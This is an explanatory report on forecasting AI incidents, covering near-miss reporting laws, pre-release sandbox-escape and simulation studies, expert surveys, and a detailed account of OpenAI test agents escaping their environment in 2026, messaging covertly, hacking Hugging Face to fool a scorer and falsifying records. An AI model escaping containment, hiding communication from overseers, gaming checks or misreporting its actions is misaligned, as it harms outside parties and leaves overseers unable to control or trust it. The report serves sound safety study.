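Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely do. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared AI with nine such industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine. They counted at least eight voluntary programmes in US aviation alone, including separate ones for pilots, flight attendants and technicians, because each group notices different problems.

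The main AI laws cover few near misses. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines by four kinds of harm, as Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

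California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, so the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no harm, but the deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

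If an AI agent leaves its test environment without deceiving anyone and does no harm, neither the EU's law nor California's requires a report. The near misses that California receives under its law should therefore all involve deception. A forecaster who treated them as a representative sample would wrongly conclude that all near misses involve deception.

Extending these laws to all near misses might not produce complete reports. Wei and Heim point out that a regulator's power to fine can discourage people from volunteering information. Few reporting systems both hold companies responsible and help them learn, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. Nuclear plants do report near misses to their regulator, but inspectors on site would notice a missing report.

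### Tens of thousands of episodes

AI companies have many near misses to study. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that these had occurred in recent months and that the total could still grow a lot. The episodes included models evading safeguards, leaving their test environments, trying to avoid monitoring and taking over websites. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

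Most of the episodes had caused no known harm, but the total isn't a count of near misses. It combines real use with internal tests, some of which were meant to provoke misbehaviour, and it includes both successful and failed attempts. Many of the failed attempts would presumably not qualify as near harm under the AI Incident Database's guide, which normally excludes cases where a built-in safeguard worked. Other episodes were more serious than near misses. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face the most severe case so far.

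The number of episodes also depends on exposure, including the number of tests. Mills reports that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company does 500,000 runs and its models misbehave in 4% of them (an invented share), it has 20,000 episodes.

Tests can also distort the mix of episodes. Suppose a company runs 900 tests that tempt an agent to leave its test environment and 100 that tempt it to leak private data, and the agent gives in 5% of the time in both. The company records 45 escapes and five leaks. Escapes make up 90% of the total because the company ran more tests for them, so that share isn't evidence of which failure is more likely in real use. Dividing by the number of tests of each type corrects this, but the company would still need to know how often real users put agents in such situations. Mills gives no breakdown by kind, so we can't use her total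 to forecast the mix.

The companies could sort the episodes themselves, and the volume needn't be an obstacle. Analysts in the first nuclear study went through a similar number of reports and kept fewer than 1%. But AI has no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, which include failure probabilities for every safeguard.

### Precursor analysis for an AI agent

A rough version is possible without such a model. As an invented example, suppose the company with the coding agent recorded 12 near misses in a year. In ten of them, a reviewer stopped a faulty update that would have wiped the customer database. In the other two, the agent found a password that wasn't meant for it and deleted a test copy of the database. The company asks what else would have had to go wrong for it to lose the real data permanently.

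| Near miss | Cases | Further failures needed | Chance per case | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 10 | Reviewer overlooks it (10%); backup is unusable (5%) | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Stray password | 2 | Agent uses it on the live database (20%) and then on the backup (25%) | 5% | 0.10 |

Stray passwords account for only 17% of the near misses but two thirds of the expected losses, mainly because one password may open both the live database and its backup, whereas a faulty update has to get past two separate safeguards.

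The company can check some of these figures by testing whether the password opens the live database and the backup, and by trying to restore the data from a backup. The agent's behaviour is harder to predict because, unlike a stuck valve, an agent may look for a way around an obstacle. Mills describes the newest models as extraordinarily persistent and cites AI executives who say that models often get past safeguards in ways that may never have occurred to a human. Multiplying the failure rates of individual safeguards could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

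Nobody appears to have tested the common cause hypothesis for AI. A test like Wright's would require a list of causes to apply to both near misses and harmful incidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three groups of causes:

- system factors, such as flawed training data
- contextual factors, such as ambiguous instructions or access to more tools than the task requires
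- cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request

To tell one cause from another, an investigator needs records of what the agent did, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the result is the same whether it misread the instruction or the instruction was unclear. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack this information because it can be sensitive. AI companies are much more likely to have it, at least for their own tests, so they are best placed to find out whether their harmless episodes have the same causes as their harmful ones.

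## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents at OpenAI had been misbehaving in similar ways since May, and outside testers had found that the newest models were very good at hacking. These warnings make the case a useful test of whether people could have forecast the kind of incident without knowing its date.

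### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, played a smaller part. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, where they copied private code and some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, after agents had set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's infrastructure.

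OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. They soon worked out the answers by other means, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they were trying to fool the check.

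METR's team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". The events of May were outside the team's remit, and OpenAI's own account is the main source for them.

### The warnings and who knew of them

| Date | Warning | Who knew before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| For about ten years | AI systems game the measure of success (reward hacking) | The public |
| Months before July | Two employees tell executives that OpenAI doesn't monitor its newest models properly during tests | OpenAI executives |
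| Before July | Models find unknown security flaws and take over simulated company networks | The public, at least in part |
| 8–13 May | Agents try to get around a block on internet access, leave notes for one another and use somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials | Apparently nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and use a shared message board | A team at OpenAI |
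| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal software service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI's incident responders |

The employees' warning became public in September, when The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that it had seen their emails. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said that no new security measures followed. As reported, their emails concerned weak monitoring rather than an attack on another company. Weak monitoring could have led to several kinds of incident.

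Most of the specific warnings never left OpenAI, and some did not reach the right people inside it. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize this when the software service failed a week later. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* that the repair accidentally cleared the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

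### Whether models could do it

*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI the day after OpenAI's disclosure, asks whether people should have seen the incident coming. It argues that the models' hacking ability should have surprised nobody. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. The testing company Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered new flaws in widely used software. On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend.

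The main attacker was a different model, which outsiders had not tested. But Epoch AI's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* concludes that the hack required no more ability than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. That seems right for the individual steps. Tests of single models revealed less about what hundreds of agents could do together, and METR found that the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

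Epoch AI makes a claim only about the models' ability to attack. It concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict, and it treats the models' choice to attack as a separate matter, since being able to do something does not mean doing it.

### Whether they would

Evidence about the models' inclinations was weaker. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all of today's leading language models, but the known cases were much milder than the break-in. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that six months earlier, a typical case involved a single agent editing the tests it had to pass or opening a file of answers it was not supposed to see.

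Cotra joined the investigation after the break-in was public and still got five things wrong. She had expected a few agents rather than hundreds, and had thought that they hardly communicated and wanted to steal answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to great lengths to falsify records of their actions. If a specialist could misjudge the incident after it had happened, nobody could have forecast it in detail beforehand. But someone could have been just as wrong about its scale, methods and motives and still have expected agents to break out of a test and attack an outside system.

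The closest public precedent came from AISI, which ran five leading models 475 times each. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident* reports that every model cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and that the cheating included attacks on systems unrelated to the task. One model, accidentally given an unsolvable task, tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems through an outside internet service, which is very similar to what happened at OpenAI. But AISI published the research only days before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, so a hindcast for 7 July probably has to leave it out.

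OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. None of these was rare at OpenAI. It had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. The conditions also reinforced one another. A persistent agent with an impossible task was more likely to search its surroundings and find the messages, so the conditions' separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

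The number of agents matters too. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of starting an attack, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an attack (an invented figure), the probability of at least one doing so would be 86%. One agent is enough, because others can join once it shares what it has found.

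Nobody appears to have measured p before July. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT can make this more than a hundred times rarer. If p falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the probability that any of 20,000 agents attacks falls from 86% to 2%. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know both which model OpenAI was running and under what conditions. Someone who thought only of OpenAI's products could reasonably have considered such an attack unlikely.

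### Whether it would happen at OpenAI

The public evidence gave little reason to single out OpenAI. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Yang (2026), in a summary of the New York Times article for the Chinese site DoNews, adds Google to the list. An outsider who was certain that one of these four companies would be first, but had no reason to favour any of them, would have given OpenAI a 25% chance.

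An insider could have given a higher probability, because by 5 July OpenAI had evidence that its agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service. The choice of target was also less arbitrary than it looks. On 13 May, an agent had used exposed Hugging Face credentials because it inferred that the material for its task might come from there, and in July agents went to Hugging Face for much the same reason. Other agents had used six people's credentials to create a project on the site on 26 May, although OpenAI has found no link between that and the July attack. These details help a forecaster only if someone notices them in time, and OpenAI seems to have pieced many of them together afterwards.

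Yang also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting nonprofit. Kokotajlo blames OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but doesn't think its competitors are much better. OpenAI has reported more alarming episodes than they have. Its models could be worse, or this could be another case of unequal reporting rates, with OpenAI having searched harder, since it reviewed millions of model runs after the break-in.

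### Hindsight and the warnings that came to nothing

Some people found the incident obvious in hindsight. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that it should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who had read the literature on AI risk. After the disclosure, Alexander himself had guessed wrong about which unreleased model was involved.

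Neither Alexander's argument nor Epoch AI's relies on a probability assigned to such an incident before July, so there is no forecast to score. A METR report from May on models from four leading companies came fairly close to one. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that agents often cheated and exploited gaps in monitoring, and that they could secretly start limited "rogue deployments", in which they run without their developer's permission. It also found that these deployments would not survive a thorough investigation. But the report assessed what agents could do, and a secret deployment is a different kind of incident from a break-in at another company.

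The decisions OpenAI's staff made at the time are better evidence than later opinions, because hindsight could not affect them. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On 5 July, responders found the takeover of the software service. A precursor analysis like those of nuclear regulators would have examined what else had to go wrong for agents to reach another company's systems. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents escaped through a different flaw. The people who restarted the tests evidently thought another escape unlikely or not very harmful. The two employees had been more worried, so opinion within the company was divided. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that it is judging with the benefit of hindsight.

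Warnings before an incident don't establish that it was foreseeable unless they were less common before incidents that never happened. Suppose specialists had discussed 40 kinds of AI failure, and four of them happened within a year. If all four had strong warnings, the failures look predictable. But if 12 of the other 36 had equally strong warnings, then only four of 16 strong warnings came true. A strong warning raised the probability from 10% to 25%, which is useful but far from obvious. (All these figures are invented.)

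The number of unfulfilled warnings is unknown, because Epoch AI and Alexander both started from the incident that occurred and looked for signs of it. METR's May warning about rogue deployments, which was based on tests of real agents, may be one. At the end of August, Cotra still described a lasting secret deployment inside an AI company as a future danger. She thought agents would probably be capable of one within six months, so the warning may still come true.

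The events of May and June were also consistent with several other outcomes. Agents might have crashed OpenAI's internal systems, attacked its cloud infrastructure or falsified the records of their tests, and by 19 July they had done all of these to some extent. A forecaster who predicted that agents would exceed their permissions and damage something would have been right several times. At least someone with OpenAI's information could have predicted this broad kind of incident with high confidence. The evidence that agents would break into another company was weaker, but strong enough to justify the small disruption of pausing the tests again.

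### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's law against unfair business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been investigating the company since the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

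OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that it was working on the problem of misaligned models and that the case targeted an issue faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it does little to rebut the claim that the incident was foreseeable, because a problem shared by every company is easier to anticipate. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" but also said that it expected such incidents to become more common as models got better at hacking.

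A court may also need less certainty than a forecaster, because in law a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. A 25% chance of a serious break-in might be enough. "Entirely foreseeable" is a stronger claim, and whether it is true depends partly on what happened after similar warnings.

OpenAI may have the records to answer that. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. With the date and outcome of each one, a forecaster could count how many had occurred by 7 July and how many of those had affected anyone outside the company. If there had been 40 and two had affected outsiders, the base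 rate for affecting outsiders would have been 5%, and the probability that at least one of the next ten would do so would have been about 40%.

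## Forecasts from pre-release tests and expert judgement

Unlike base rates and near misses, pre-release tests and expert judgement can be used before anything has gone wrong. They can therefore identify a kind of incident that no database contains, which the Good–Turing estimate cannot do.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

If a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, N uses should produce about N × p failures. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for OpenAI's agents in July. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses should happen about ten times in a million uses. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in those million uses is about one in 22,000.

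The calculation can also give a mix. Suppose a model invents a court decision in one of every 1,000 legal questions and reveals private data in one of every 100,000 customer-service chats. With 10,000 legal questions and five million chats a year, a forecaster should expect 10 invented decisions and 50 leaks. The leak is a hundred times rarer per use but five times as common overall. (All these figures are invented.)

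*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the first formula to models that each produced 9,000 answers to the same 90 prompts. Models with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in expected failures. The comparison also depended on how failure was defined. Broader definitions included gibberish or answers to requests the model should have refused, and some models produced more of these than others.

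Tests often find no cases of the most serious failures. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 3,000 failures over a million uses.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to get more information from tests that a model passes. A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth try. The team measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer. For a specific harmful sentence, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

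Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually include one with a higher probability. The team found that the highest probability rises in a regular way. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks its logarithm by a roughly constant factor, which is one half in the invented example below.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | Source |
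|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answers, but could still forecast that some request among 100,000 would produce a harmful answer 10% of the time. The team fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in each test set. The form of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

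For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples to forecast the worst request in larger ones. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, but the average error across all sample sizes was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

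The team also tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case in these tests were off by only five percentage points on average, but the models answered multiple-choice questions, and their answers may not reflect what they would do as agents.

These experiments tested extrapolation from a few requests to many from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not examine what happens when real users ask different things from testers, or when attackers change their approach after a refusal. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas popular models answer billions of requests a day.

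### Predicted and observed rates after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what the models did after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they counted the same categories in real conversations. The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes, although the method included an update made after the release.

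When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some categories. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But copying the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this simple method in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was better in 8, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

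The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

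Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that a simulation can reveal a new kind of failure. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search that Williams and colleagues later ran on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found it. Nobody had to think of the behaviour beforehand and write a test for it. But this was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in the period, so the method has been tested this way only once, after the fact.

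Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than chance and good enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

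Simulation is less suited to rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Simulations also count misbehaviour rather than incidents, and some misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have searched the web, usually harms nobody. Forecasting the mix of incidents therefore requires estimating how often each misbehaviour leads to harm.

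### Why a tempting test overstates the rate

Many safety tests deliberately create situations in which a model is likely to misbehave. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one such test, which Anthropic now runs before releasing a model. An agent gets a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and put something useful outside it, such as a file or a password.

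According to Yang's (2026) DoNews report on Siren, Claude Opus 5.5 and the other recent models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Someone might take a rate of 1.5%, near the top of that range, and conclude that a million agent sessions would produce 15,000 such escapes. But the 1.5% applies only when the sandbox has a hole and something tempting lies beyond it. The rate in real use is a product:

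misuse per session = chance of a tempting opening × chance that the model misuses it × chance that safeguards fail

If one session in 10,000 has such an opening, a million sessions would produce 1.5 cases of misuse with safeguards that stop nothing, and 0.15 with safeguards that stop nine in ten. The one in 10,000 and the nine in ten are invented figures. Anthropic cautions that Siren's results are not probabilities for real use.

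This calculation depends heavily on safeguards. Siren's models ran without the protections in Anthropic's products, as did Opus 5.5 in the agent tests in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Telling a model what kind of sandbox it was in, what it could access and when to stop and report a problem reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic added two further protections, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

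Records of real use give much lower rates, but the units differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during the company's internal use of an earlier model. A completion is a single output, and a long agent session can contain hundreds. If each session had 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of sessions.

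Rates also vary between groups of users. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission, such as adding unreviewed code to the main version of a program. Transluce's own 3,671 sessions contained none. The two groups used different models for different work, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The reference class problem applies here too, because a company that based its forecast on the public sessions could be wrong by a factor of twenty or more.

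Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because models often recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. However, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's examination of Opus 5.5's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 36% of audit transcripts, and that the figure for the newer Mythos 5.2 was 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

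The failure rate in a test that tempts the model may be higher than in real use because real temptations are rare, or lower because the model behaved better than usual during the test. The rate is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and one genuine escape shows that this kind of failure is possible. Forecasting the rate in real use also requires estimating the other factors by which the test rate is multiplied, often without data.

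### Splitting a risk into steps

Assessors can organise such estimates with probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear regulators use to rate near misses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI systems. Assessors start with a system's features, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace the paths by which each feature could lead to harm, assign each path ranges of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions.

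For a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, one path might start with a customer who hides instructions in a message. If 1 in 1,000 messages contains such instructions, the agent obeys 2% of them and the company's checks miss half of those refunds, the company should expect ten fraudulent refunds per million messages. A second path might start with the agent misreading an honest request. By comparing the totals, the company can forecast which kind of loss will be more common, even if it has never had either. (These figures are invented.)

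Estimates for some steps can come from tests and others from records of use, but experts have to guess the rest. Splitting the risk into steps shows which numbers are guesses but doesn't make the guesses better. Assessors can also include only the paths they have thought of. A nuclear plant's design limits what can happen, whereas OpenAI's agents built a message board that nobody had planned for.

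### What 272 experts expected

Researchers can also ask experts directly about each kind of harm. A Delphi study does this in several rounds. The experts first answer separately, then see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without a meeting in which the most senior or talkative person dominates.

Researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025 (Noetel, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). For each of the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies add no further protections against AI risks, and one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective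 steps.

Without further protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They expected the most severe harm from five:

1. dangerous capabilities in AI systems
2. competitive dynamics, such as companies or countries racing to develop AI
3. weapons and cyberattacks
4. centralisation of power
5. false information

With pragmatic steps, there were still five risks above 10%, but environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment had replaced competitive dynamics and false information. All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

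These figures are high partly because of where the threshold for a catastrophe is set. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives as examples more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Fraud could plausibly cost $100 billion worldwide over five years without any event that people would call a disaster. The reported figures are also averages. If nine experts say 2% and one says 85%, the average is just over 10%, even though nearly all of them consider a catastrophe unlikely.

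Combining the 18 probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake, because the risks overlap. For example, a race between companies could lead one of them to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which somebody then uses for a cyberattack. This single catastrophe would count under three headings. If each risk had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would equal the highest single probability.

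The forecasts can't be checked properly until the period ends. Even if the risks are independent, which makes a catastrophe more likely, 18 risks of 10% each over five years leave about a 68% chance of no catastrophe in any one year. A quiet first year would therefore be only weak evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

Another reason for caution is that the panel included specialists in AI safety, risk and governance, who know the subject but may have chosen it because they were already worried. Experts who were less worried to begin with might give lower figures. If they were less worried about all the risks to a similar degree, the ranking would change less than the probabilities.

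### Why the worst kinds are rarely the most common

The experts' ranking looks very different from the contents of the AI Incident Database.

| Among the experts' five most severe | What the database contains |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Few cases; most system failures involve too little capability |
| Competitive dynamics | Part of a domain with 4 of the 215 incidents in 2024 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Very few of the recent incidents with malicious actors |
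| Centralisation of power | In the same domain as competitive dynamics |
| False information | 105 of 988 incidents |

Only false information is both in the experts' top five and common in the database. Frauds, scams and targeted manipulation are also common in the database, but the experts did not rank them in the top five.

This doesn't mean that either is wrong, because they answer different questions. The database indicates which kind is most frequent, and the experts estimated how much harm each kind could do. Suppose AI is used for 80 frauds that cost $50,000 each, while there is a 5% chance of one cyberattack that costs $100 billion. The expected loss from fraud is $4 million, and from the cyberattack it is $5 billion. Yet the next incident is almost certain to be a fraud. (These figures are invented.)

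The difference in severity has to be very large to reverse the order, but AI risks probably differ that much. A false entry in a medical record affects one patient, while a weapon or an attack on a power grid could affect millions. A forecaster should therefore use frequency to forecast what kind of incident will come next, and severity to decide which incidents deserve the most preparation.

Some of the experts' risks are also not events that an incident database would record. Competition between AI companies is a condition that makes many incidents more likely, and the centralisation of power is a gradual process. The two lists therefore differ partly because common kinds of incident differ from severe ones, and partly, again, because some kinds are reported more than others.

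The result that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance does little to help a forecaster predict which kind of catastrophe will come first, because it rules out little. The ranking is more useful, but it combines the chance of a catastrophe with the severity of lesser harms, so the top-ranked risk is not necessarily the most likely to cause the first catastrophe.

### Old lists and later events

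Older predictions have had time to come true. In his 2016 paper *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed past AI failures and drew from them the general rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. He used this rule to make eight predictions about systems that were then new or did not yet exist.

At least six of Yampolskiy's predictions have come true, wholly or in part. Software has written unfunny jokes, mistaken sarcasm for sincerity, misunderstood film plots and created dull virtual worlds, so often that nobody would report these failures as incidents. Yampolskiy also predicted that hiring software would be biased and so choose poor employees. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's applications, which confirms the bias but not that the tool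 chose poor employees. He also predicted that AI doctors would make mistakes no human doctor would. In 2025 physicians described a man who had poisoned himself with sodium bromide, which he used instead of table salt after consulting ChatGPT. This was bad advice rather than the misdiagnosis Yampolskiy had in mind.

He also predicted that a robot on Mars would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater, which has not happened. The closest case is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which landed too hard in January 2024 and could not fly again. The probable cause was that its navigation system could not find enough landmarks in the sand.

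Six of the eight predictions were correct, but they were easy to get right because "eventually" sets no deadline and nearly every system sometimes fails at its task. The rule is more useful for listing possible failures, because anyone who knows what a new product is for can name its most obvious failure. An AI medical scribe, for example, will sometimes record things the patient never said.

A better test of such a list is how many of the common kinds of incident it includes. The rule works well for failures of capability or robustness, which account for about a quarter of the 988 incidents on the database's MIT page. It does not cover deepfake scams, in which the software does what its makers intended. A forecaster who relied on the rule alone would not have predicted misuse, the largest kind of incident in 2024.

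In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, separating those already observed from those they only anticipated. The anticipated risks included four malicious uses: fraud and targeted manipulation, cheaper disinformation, help with cyberattacks, and illegitimate surveillance or censorship.

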